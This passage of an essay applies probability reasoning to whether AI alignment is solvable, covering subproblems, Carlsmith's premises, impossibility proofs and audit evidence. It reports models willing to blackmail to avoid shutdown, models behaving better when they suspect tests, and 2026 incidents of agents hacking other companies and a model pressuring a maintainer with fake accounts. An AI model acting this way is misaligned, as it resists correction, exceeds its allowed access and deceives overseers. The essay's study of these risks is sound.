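To apply the model to alignment, someone would have to choose h, v and the two rates, and they could again default to one half for each probability. The result depends heavily on v. If only one method in 100 is valid, trying ten methods thoroughly raises the credence in "impossible" from 50% to only 53%, because nearly all of them would have failed even if alignment were solvable.

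## What happens when alignment is split into subproblems?

Models with a single threshold treat alignment as one problem that people either solve or don't. Researchers mostly work on parts of it, and five of these subproblems come up again and again:

- **Specification:** stating what people want from a system precisely enough to train it.
- **Oversight:** judging the work of a system that is smarter than whoever is judging it.
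- **Generalisation:** getting good behaviour to carry over to situations that training didn't cover.
- **Interpretability:** reading a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does.
- **Verification:** establishing that the finished system really is aligned.

A newcomer who can't judge any of these could give each a 1/2 probability of being solved within some fixed budget. To get a probability for alignment as a whole, they also need to know how many of the five must be solved, and whether solving one makes the others more likely to be solved.

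### All five or any one

Suppose alignment requires solving all five subproblems, and they are independent, so that solving one doesn't change the chance of solving the others. The chance of success is then (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3%. If solving any one of them is enough, alignment fails only when all five fail, so the chance of success is 1 − 1/32 = 31/32, or about 97%. The same newcomer would have said 1/2 if asked directly about alignment.

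If alignment is split into five independent, equally likely parts, a probability of 1/2 for the whole requires a probability of about 0.87 for each part if all five are needed, or 0.13 if any one is enough. Someone who assigns 1/2 to solving alignment therefore can't also assign 1/2 to each part in either case.

The real structure is probably between these extremes. Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that judging models by their behaviour will get harder as they improve, because more capable models can act aligned more convincingly in tests. He sees no similar reason why checking a model's internal reasoning must get harder, so interpretability might make up for a failure of oversight. If success at either would also make verification possible, alignment requires specification, generalisation and at least one of oversight and interpretability. The probability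 is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16, or about 19%.

The number of subproblems also matters. Suppose the newcomer splits oversight into judging work that people can partly check and judging work that they can't check at all, and gives each half a probability of 1/2. If alignment requires everything on the list, its probability falls from 1/32 to 1/64, because oversight now has a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2, even though it is the same problem. Splitting a requirement into more requirements makes success look less likely, whereas splitting "solvable" into more kinds of solution in a partition made it look more likely. Neither change reflects new evidence about AI.

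### When success on one part helps predict the rest

Treating the subproblems as independent is a strong assumption. If researchers learned to interpret neural networks well, oversight and verification would probably become easier. If networks turned out to be too complex to understand, several subproblems could remain unsolved for that reason.

We can represent this simply by giving all five subproblems the same unknown success rate, θ. For a given θ, the chance of solving all five is θ^5, and we average this over a prior for θ. With a uniform prior, the average is the integral of θ^5 from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.

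Taking the subproblems one at a time shows why this is so much higher than 1/32. Under the rule of succession, each success raises the chance of the next:

- **Uniform prior:** 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6
- **Jeffreys prior:** 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 × 9/10 ≈ 0.25
- **Haldane prior (limit):** 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/2

Each subproblem on its own still has a probability of 1/2. The probability for the whole depends on the structure and on how strongly the parts are linked:

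| What alignment requires | Independent | Uniform | Jeffreys | Haldane (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3% | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| Specification, generalisation, and either oversight or interpretability | 19% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Any three | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Any one | 97% | 83% | 75% | 50% |

In the Haldane limit, people solve either all five subproblems or none, so the five amount to a single problem and the split doesn't change the chance of solving alignment. If the outcomes are linked any less strongly, the chance of solving all five is below 1/2.

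Correlation between failures matters just as much when developers combine several safety techniques and hope that at least one holds. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques, each with a 0.1 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability is still 0.1, so the other nine techniques add no protection.

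Even a moderate link would make a large difference. Suppose the ten share an unknown failure rate that averages 0.1 and follows a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which makes low rates more likely than high ones. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1 in 92,000, roughly 100,000 times higher than if they failed independently. Most of this risk comes from the unlikely cases in which the shared rate is far above 0.1.

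Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest techniques are training on people's ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three share almost all their weaknesses. They all adjust a model after the same kind of initial training, and they all need judging an answer to be easier than producing it. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering, which changes the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour, doesn't depend on a judge, but a model that learned early to deceive might get around it.

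Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It relies more on argument than on experiments, and you can't tell from a list of shared weaknesses how often techniques would fail together, since techniques that share six unlikely weaknesses could be safer together than techniques that share one likely weakness.

### Adding up Hubinger's threats

Hubinger has put numbers on three ways that generalisation could go wrong. In a presentation in early 2024, he gave these chances of each becoming catastrophic:

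- **Initial training (5 to 10%):** training a large enough model to predict text makes it misaligned without any further training.
- **Personas (10 to 15%):** further training by reward accidentally selects a misaligned character from among those the model can play.
- **Long tasks (20 to 25%):** enough reward-based training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, selects agents that seek resources and power.

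By late 2025 he had lowered his estimate for the first to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict had remained predictors as they grew instead of becoming agents with their own goals. He still considers the third the most worrying.

He doesn't combine the figures. At their midpoints of 7.5%, 12.5% and 22.5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the threats overlap:

| Relation between the threats | Sum | Early 2024 | With the first at 3% |
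|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 − 0.925 × 0.875 × 0.775 | 37% | 34% |
| Exclusive (at most one can happen) | 7.5% + 12.5% + 22.5% | 42.5% | 38% |
| Nested (the smaller happen only if the largest does) | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The unstated relation between the threats affects the total more than the width of Hubinger's ranges does. If the threats are independent, using all the low ends or all the high ends of his early-2024 ranges moves the total only between 32% and 43%. If they are nested, his later change to the first threat does not change the total.

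The persona threat and the long-task threat, as he describes them, partly overlap. He expects misalignment to become harder to detect as models improve, which would make both threats worse. But the first involves a model that switches between characters, and the second involves a model that consistently pursues its own goals. A single model is unlikely to be a clear case of both, though one model could be the first kind and another the second.

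These totals don't measure the chance that alignment is unsolvable. Developers could cause a catastrophe by ignoring a method that works, and an unsolvable problem might do no harm if nobody built the relevant systems. The three threats also concern only one of the five subproblems. Hubinger discusses oversight as a separate reason for difficulty but gives no figure for it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

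Instead of adding up separate threats, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the risk from misaligned AI by 2070 as a chain of six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, went through the same premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
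|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
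| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%. He added perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the premises aren't independent. By the same rule, the five subproblems' probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 multiply to 1/6.

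The third premise is the closest to a claim about alignment, but it concerns relative difficulty, not whether a method exists. The superforecasters gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did that alignment would be hard, yet they put the overall risk at 1%, compared with his 5%. A low estimate of catastrophe is therefore compatible with pessimism about alignment, since forecasters can expect developers to notice problems in time or expect the damage to stay limited.

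### Do long chains push estimates down?

Yudkowsky argues that estimates like this one tend to come out too low, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a probability of 50%, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote about it in 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

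Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such estimates. People don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone well. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

The first mistake can be large. In the shared-rate model, which puts a uniform prior on a single success rate for all six stages, the initial chance of passing them all is 1/7, or 14%, instead of 2%. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 5/6 × 6/7 = 5/7, or 71%. The close match with the markets is partly luck, because traders knew much more about the race than how many stages were left.

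In Carlsmith's chain, small errors in the same direction compound quickly. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points would increase the result from 5% to 12%, and lowering them by ten would reduce it to about 2%. Discussing his report, *Threat Model Literature Review* makes the related point that few people are calibrated well enough to put nearly 100% on any premise.

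Carlsmith lists all three worries himself. He replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events really do require many conditions. A bias in one method doesn't prove that another method is better. He also redid the estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. When he tried low and high values for those six, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

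Jeff Kaufman also defended the method. Yudkowsky had also criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman said his probabilities already took the earlier steps into account, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and how useful it had been, before anyone called it a fallacy.

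The opposite bias is possible too. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, considers Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith's model requires six conditions for a catastrophe, whereas Soares thinks any of several conditions could cause one. But a list of dangers is as easy to lengthen as a list of stages, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten independent dangers of 10% each give a 65% chance of catastrophe, and 20 give 88%. Choosing to list what must go wrong or what must go right can affect the estimate more than any single number on the list.

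### Checking an estimate built from parts

One precaution is to estimate the probability of solving alignment as a whole before estimating the subproblems, and then compare the two. If someone gives alignment 50% but their probabilities for the subproblems multiply to 3%, at least one of those figures needs to change. It would be better still for different people to make the two estimates, so that nobody adjusts one to match the other.

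When a direct estimate and a split one disagree, the split one may be better. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) found little research on whether splitting a yes-or-no question into steps improves forecasts, so he or she tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 100 questions from a forecasting site. On a logarithmic score where zero is perfect, the forecasts that multiplied steps got −0.206 and the direct forecasts got −0.439. niplav had expected the direct forecasts to score better, and now suspects that splitting pushes probabilities towards zero but also leads to clearer thinking, which matters more. However, the comparison was biased towards splitting because the instructions for the direct forecasts asked for only a number, so splitting may have helped simply by giving the model room to reason.

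A person who splits alignment into subproblems should also state how the subproblems depend on each other. A good way to do this is to estimate each probability assuming the earlier subproblems have been solved: "If people had solved specification, oversight and interpretability, how likely would they be to solve generalisation?" Someone who first gave generalisation 1/2 and still answers 1/2 is claiming that the three successes are no reason to be more optimistic about it. The uniform prior would give 4/5. Someone who can't choose one kind of dependence can report the totals for several, as in the table of Hubinger's threats.

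People may also be able to bypass some subproblems. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, alignment researcher Alex Turner criticises a common plan to write a measure that fully captures what people want, then build a system that cares only about scoring well on it. Turner thinks both steps are unnecessary and that either may be harder than alignment itself.

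Turner's example is a system meant to make diamonds. If it cares about how many diamonds a judge expects from its plans, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the judge, which it wouldn't have if it cared about diamonds themselves. Turner compares the measure used in training to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like it. He adds that people didn't get their values by learning to maximise a perfect measure.

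If he is right, multiplying the chances of the two steps gives the chance that one plan works, not the chance that alignment is solvable. Suppose each step has a 30% chance and they are independent, so the plan has a 9% chance. If a different approach has an independent 40% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.91 × 0.6, or about 45%. Failures at a step also matter less if another approach can bypass it. Turner notes that nobody has managed to write a safe measure even for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. That is bad news for someone who thinks alignment needs such a measure, but it hardly matters otherwise.

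Generalisation looks much harder to bypass. In Dung and Mai's comparison, six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise from their training in dangerous ways. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers may not want to use it. If alignment requires either solving generalisation or finding a way around it, the probability of alignment can't exceed the sum of those two chances. Someone who puts them at 40% and 10% can't give alignment more than 50%, however optimistic they are about the other four subproblems.

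## Can proofs and experiments make the choice of prior unimportant?

A prior matters less once strong evidence arrives. We measure the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To take the evidence into account, we multiply the odds of the claim by this ratio:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that some result is 20 times as likely if alignment is solvable as if it isn't. A prior of 1/2 means odds of 1 to 1, which become 20 to 1, or 95%. A prior of 4/5 means odds of 4 to 1, which become 80 to 1, or 99%. These are the results for four of the earlier lists:

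| List | Prior for "solvable" | After 20-to-1 evidence for it | After 20-to-1 evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three obstacles, plus "solvable" | 25% | 87% | 2% |
| Solvable or not | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Olah's levels | 80% | 99% | 17% |
| Martin's levels | 90% | 99% | 31% |

The highest and lowest of the four priors start 65 percentage points apart. The gap shrinks to about 12 points after the favourable evidence and 29 points after the unfavourable evidence. Bringing all four within five points of each other would take evidence of about 55 to 1 in favour or 165 to 1 against.

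The odds themselves never converge. After the favourable evidence, someone who started with a 1/2 probability that alignment is solvable gives a 1/21 chance that it is unsolvable, while someone who started at 4/5 gives a 1/81 chance. Their odds still differ by a factor of four, which could matter to anyone deciding how much to spend on a backup plan.

Several weaker results can add up to strong evidence. Five independent results, each twice as likely if alignment is solvable as if it isn't, have a combined likelihood ratio of 2^5 = 32. But if all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, such as that models can't tell when researchers are testing them, together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone.

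A proof that no method can achieve alignment would lower every prior in the table to 0, and a method that demonstrably worked would raise them all to 1. Several researchers have published proofs that some form of alignment is impossible, so the effect on the priors depends on exactly what they have proved.

### No test works on every possible system

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some computer programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this theorem to AI. Suppose a verifier could tell whether any given AI always behaves acceptably. We could then build an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves well if the verdict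 is "misaligned". The verdict is wrong either way, so no verifier can be right about every AI.

Developers only need to verify the AIs they build, though, not every possible AI. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts lists correctly either, but a programmer can prove that a particular one does. Melo and colleagues similarly suggest building AI from parts that provably behave well, combined in ways that preserve this behavior.

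They also describe a simpler method, in which a judge program checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The combined system always satisfies the judge, as long as the model finishes its calculation. An agent that runs in a loop might never finish, so they would force it to stop after a fixed number of steps. The hardest part is writing a judge that captures what people want, which is the subproblem of specification.

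Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts that Rice's theorem applies so widely. He finds that we can't in general use it to settle whether a test could exist for traits such as being moral or contained.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would need supervision too. But he accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, though the calculation may be impractically long. Developers could therefore check each new version before running it, but they would have to reject any version they couldn't check.

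### How much testing would be enough?

An ideal test for alignment would never pass a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and finish in a reasonable time. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no test can do all three over an unlimited range of inputs, although a test can do any two.

Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold, θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on numbers between those two, so a tester who tries no number in that range can't tell which system is aligned. Any n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a tester who refuses to pass any misaligned system must also reject the aligned systems whose thresholds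 lie in the gap, which cover a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

The loss in this example is small, at 5% of all thresholds with nine tests and 0.05% with 999. A tester who knows where the boundary is needs only one test, at 0.05, to distinguish the two systems. Someone who could read θ directly would need no tests. This part of Agarwal's argument therefore applies to testers who see only outputs, whereas interpretability researchers hope to read something like θ inside real networks.

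Reading a real network is much harder than reading one number. Agarwal also argues that checking such properties is NP-hard for ordinary networks, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for systems with unlimited memory, but Agarwal notes that current language models have limited memory and precision, so only the weaker NP-hardness result applies to them.

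Agarwal also trained a small network to give outputs of at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. A fast checker that never gives a false assurance could certify this for 49% of the region but not for 64% or more. The network was only about 95% accurate, so some outputs in the region may really have been below 0.5, in which case certifying all of it would have been a mistake.

### Perfect safety and tolerable risk

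In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes further and argues that alignment through machine learning rests on a contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they can't write out every rule, but Yao says they could make it safe only with examples that cover every rule. The same reasoning would imply that no network can learn addition without seeing nearly every sum. The network in Belrose and Pope's example learned it from a tiny fraction of them, so learning a rule from incomplete examples is possible, even if it doesn't always work.

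Yao also proves that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. One bad output is enough to prove a system unsafe, but no known method can always prove quickly that a system has none. Yao extends the result to systems that may make some errors, but only if the tolerated error rate is below the smallest possible rate above zero, which is the same as tolerating no errors. For example, a system with 30 yes-or-no inputs can face 2^30, or about a billion, situations, so if all are equally likely, its smallest possible error rate above zero is about one in a billion.

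A looser standard is much easier to check. If a system passes 300 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of such situations. Yao replies that powerful AI would need an error rate of at most one in a billion. Confirming that rate by random testing would take about three billion tests without a failure. Even at that rate, a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 12 days.

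Another reason Yao insists on the worst case is that a capable system with the wrong goals would look for unusual situations in which its safeguards fail, and might behave well in tests to avoid detection. This is a good reason not to rely on random tests, but developers might still be able to build a system without such goals.

Another of Yao's theorems states that a system chosen at random from the space of possible systems has zero probability of being safe. This result also depends on how strict the standard is. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random, very simple systems (0.372%) had a hazard rate below 1%, so someone choosing at random would need about 270 tries to find one.

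### Agreeing on what to want

Alignment could also fail because there is too much to communicate. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, imagines N agents, some human and some AI, who must nearly agree about M objectives. If ε is the largest disagreement they can accept, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case grows at least in proportion to:

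M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The minimum applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Agents that learn by sampling possible situations can require far more than the minimum, because they may need an enormous number of samples to notice a rare danger. Nayebi concludes that some reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people intended, is inevitable somewhere. He recommends focusing oversight on the situations where failure would do the most harm.

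But Nayebi also constructs procedures that let the agents reach agreement, and he calls alignment "tractable in principle" if people limit the number of objectives and exploit the structure of the task. His theorems therefore address the resources needed for agreement more than whether a method exists. They also leave out part of the problem, since a deceptive system could agree perfectly with people about what they want and still not do it.

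### Does reliable-enough alignment remain possible?

Großmann cites Agarwal and Yao to support his claim that alignment isn't solvable, but he describes their theorems as worst-case results that don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. He also agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. His main remaining concern is scale. For example, if a system fails once in ten million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it will fail 100 times a day. People could tolerate this if each failure meant a lost file, but not if even one could mean a permanent loss of control.

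*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that if a model passes 99.9% of its tests, the 0.1% it fails are more informative than the 99.9% it passes, because a claim that the model is safe has to rule out failures like those. This is a reason to demand a lot of evidence before calling a system aligned, but it doesn't show that no system could meet the demand.

If "solvable" means that a fast, general test can certify any AI without error, these proofs should bring the probability close to zero, whatever the prior. But if it means that some method can make AI systems reliably act as intended, the theorems would be true whether or not such a method exists. Their likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a prior of 1/2 or 4/5 should barely move.

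### What current models show about the subproblems

Experiments can test parts of alignment that the theorems leave open. Specification, for example, has turned out to be easier than many researchers feared. Transformer reports that in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI would ever understand human values, because many of the most impressive systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Language models learn much of this from human writing. But a model that understands what people want may not act on it, so this is weaker evidence about generalisation than about specification.

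*Alignment is not solved* takes its best evidence on generalisation from automated audits. One AI system puts a model in a difficult scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another judges what the model does. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much less misaligned between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Earlier models were often willing to blackmail people to avoid shutdown. Leike reports that fairly simple changes to the training data reduced such misbehaviour to essentially zero.

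Models may behave better in audits because they recognise that they are being tested. Leike's team found a set of training data that made one model much more suspicious of tests. After they removed the data, the model was less suspicious and less misaligned, which suggests that suspicion explains only a small part of the improvement. Großmann cites contrary evidence from a study in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often during such tests.

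Hubinger answered this kind of optimism two months before Leike's post. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that researchers have so far dealt only with misaligned characters that are easy to catch, because the models write down their bad reasoning or misbehave openly. He expects more capable models to play different characters. A weak model can imitate a villainous AI from fiction but is bad at imitating a real superintelligence, so training selects against imitating a real one. As models improve, training may start to favour their best prediction of how a real superintelligence would behave, and a misaligned version of that character could be much better at hiding its misalignment.

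Someone who accepts Hubinger's argument should give the successful audits a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose developers would fix the easy problems with probability 0.9 if alignment is solvable and 0.8 if it isn't. The ratio is then 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises a credence of 50% only to 53%. Someone who thinks developers would probably fail at the easy problems if alignment is unsolvable might put the second probability at 0.3. The ratio is then 3, and the credence rises to 75%. The two people have the same prior and accept the same results, but they disagree about what those results imply for harder problems.

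The evidence on oversight is less encouraging. Leike says his team spent much of 2025 working on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no clear test of success, but made little progress. The team isn't sure why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which people have reliable answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its techniques don't help. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt agree that overseeing systems much more capable than people is still unsolved.

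Leike hopes to avoid solving it directly. Developers would first build a trustworthy AI that is as good as people at alignment research, then have it work out how to align more capable systems. He argues that if people could find a solution, so could an AI researcher of human ability. This plan makes success within a limited time more likely if a solution exists, but it isn't evidence that one exists. A reader of his post commented that human researchers correct each other partly because they make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model could all make the same one.

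Evidence on interpretability and verification mostly concerns small parts of the problem. For example, Leike's team examined a model's internals to estimate how much its suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. This is useful but falls far short of proving that the model has the intended goals.

### Changed estimates and the incidents of 2026

According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough.

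If Dalrymple updated by the formula above, we can calculate how strong his evidence must have been. Moving from 40% to 8% divides the odds of extinction by about 8, and from 50% to 5% divides them by 19. Hubinger's lower estimate for misalignment from initial training divides the odds by about 2.6, using the midpoints of his ranges.

These figures concern catastrophe, which depends on much more than whether alignment is solvable, including how much effort goes into safety. Greenblatt, for example, has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Changed estimates are also not separate evidence for someone who has already considered the results behind them. Counting both Leike's audits and the opinions of people they persuaded would count the same results twice.

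Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso also changed their minds before the most serious incidents of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, recounts how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside its task but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

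In another July test, the UK AI Security Institute found that an Anthropic model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Six months earlier, Leike had reported that one kind of misbehaviour had nearly disappeared from Anthropic's tests. In replays of the scenario, newer models attacked less often, but their outputs more often described the scenario as a test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that some researchers think companies are racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind.

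The incidents are strong evidence that nobody has solved alignment yet. They also give some reason to doubt that developers will solve it soon, since they happened at companies that employ many alignment researchers. They are much weaker evidence about whether alignment is solvable in principle, because systems trained with imperfect methods under commercial pressure would probably misbehave whether or not it is. Early boilers exploded too, although people later learned to make them safe.

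### Track records and the choice of comparisons

Another kind of evidence is how often people have solved similar problems. Suppose, for illustration, that they have solved three of ten comparable problems. Laplace's rule, the Jeffreys prior and Walley's model with s = 2 then give these chances for the next one, with two other records for comparison:

| Record | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Walley's range |
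|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 solved | 33% | 32% | 25% to 42% |
| 4 of 10 solved | 42% | 41% | 33% to 50% |
| 8 of 10 solved | 75% | 77% | 67% to 83% |

The choice of cases matters far more here than the choice of prior. One person might compare alignment with famous conjectures in mathematics and find that people have solved three of ten. Another might compare it with making new technologies safe and find that people have succeeded in eight of ten cases. Walley's ranges for the two records don't overlap.

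Choosing a comparison class also means choosing a partition, but of past problems instead of possible outcomes. Alignment can be classed as a theoretical problem, a safety problem or an attempt to control something more capable than the people controlling it. A narrower class may resemble alignment more closely but usually has fewer members. The narrowest class, getting systems that are more capable than people to act as intended, contains only alignment.

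People must also decide what to measure. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares alignment with the steam engine, using an estimate, made with an AI model, of the work on steam safety from about 1700 to 1900. The estimate counts only people who worked mainly on safety. Including engineers who sometimes made an engine safer while doing other work would make the problem look harder, even though the engines would be the same.

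Mathematics offers a clearer record, because a proof usually establishes that a problem is solved. AI Impacts, the project that surveyed AI researchers, collected data on how long well-known conjectures stayed open. The times roughly fitted a constant yearly chance of resolution, with about half the conjectures resolved after 100 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has a 1 − 2^(−0.1) ≈ 7% chance of being resolved in the next decade. But the data cover conjectures people remembered as notable, so they probably leave out many that mathematicians settled quickly.

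Such a record can go out of date quickly, as the results of 2026 show. Until November, the Riemann hypothesis would have counted as unsolved. If it had been one of the seven unsolved cases in the ten above, Alpöge's proof would have changed the record to four of ten and raised the uniform prior's answer from 33% to 42%. P versus NP would still count as unsolved. Because an unsolved problem may still be solvable, a record like this measures success by a certain date and doesn't directly measure how many problems have solutions.

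Researchers also settled a long-standing question about how many steps it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, an exponent of 9/4 means about ten times as many steps as an exponent of 2, ignoring constant factors.

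Whether this counts as a success depends on the question. Researchers now know the exponent and have a faster method than before, but those who hoped for a method with an exponent of 2 have learned that none exists. Alignment could have a similar outcome, with methods that make systems much more reliable than today's and a proven limit on how reliable they can become. Someone who had listed only "solvable" and "unsolvable" would then have to decide which one had happened.

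It is also unclear whether AI's success in mathematics makes alignment more likely to be solved. Computers can check formal proofs, so an AI system can try many ideas and test which ones work. Much alignment research is closer to Leike's hard fuzzy tasks, which nobody can check this way. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence about the parts of alignment that people can state precisely, such as proving that a network never gives a certain output, than about the rest.

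### Can evidence settle the matter at all?

The 2026 essay that imagined languages built around Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's ideas argues that evidence of this kind will never make priors unimportant. Astronomers who start with different estimates of the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth soon agree, because each new observation of its orbit helps them predict its path. With AI, a view on which disaster is likely and a view on which society adapts can both explain everything that has happened so far. Another year without disaster fits both equally well, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the prior hardly changes.

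The essay adds that new evidence can make people disagree more. Suppose two people start at 50% and then learn that a new model is very good at finding security flaws. One thinks this is twice as likely if alignment is solvable as if it isn't, perhaps because it shows how well developers can direct a model's abilities. The other thinks it is half as likely, perhaps because it shows how quickly those abilities are outgrowing human control. They end up at 67% and 33%. If further results keep moving their estimates in different directions, the gap may grow and shrink many times without closing.

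A reader replied that strong evidence is common. The inhabitants of a planet that had never been hit could still use physics to predict what would happen if they saw a moon-sized rock heading for it. Likewise, disagreements about AI concern algorithms, economics and politics, and there are plenty of everyday facts about all of these. The reader thought a perfectly patient reasoner could use those facts to reach a confident answer from any prior.

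The essay's author answered that the planet's inhabitants would agree about how collisions work, whereas people disagree about the basic mechanisms that make AI safe or dangerous. More data helps only if the rival views make different predictions. That is correct as a point about probability, but the views people hold sometimes do. For example, they made different predictions about initial training, which is why Hubinger could lower his estimate for that threat.

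The other threats he describes are harder to test with current models. He and Leike can look at the same models at the same company and still disagree about what to expect from these threats. The essay suggests agreeing in advance on early signs that both sides would interpret the same way. Hubinger's plan to study deliberately misaligned models could provide some of these signs.

For example, researchers could train a small model to run a simulated business for a long time, then look for hidden attempts to gain power. Suppose a pessimistic theory gives such attempts a probability of 60% and an optimistic one gives them 10%. Someone who starts out giving each theory a probability of 50% should raise the pessimistic one to 6/7, or about 86%, if the attempts appear. If they don't, the likelihood ratio for the pessimistic theory is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44, and its probability falls to 31%. The two sides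 would have to write down their probabilities before the experiment, because afterwards each could claim to have expected the result.
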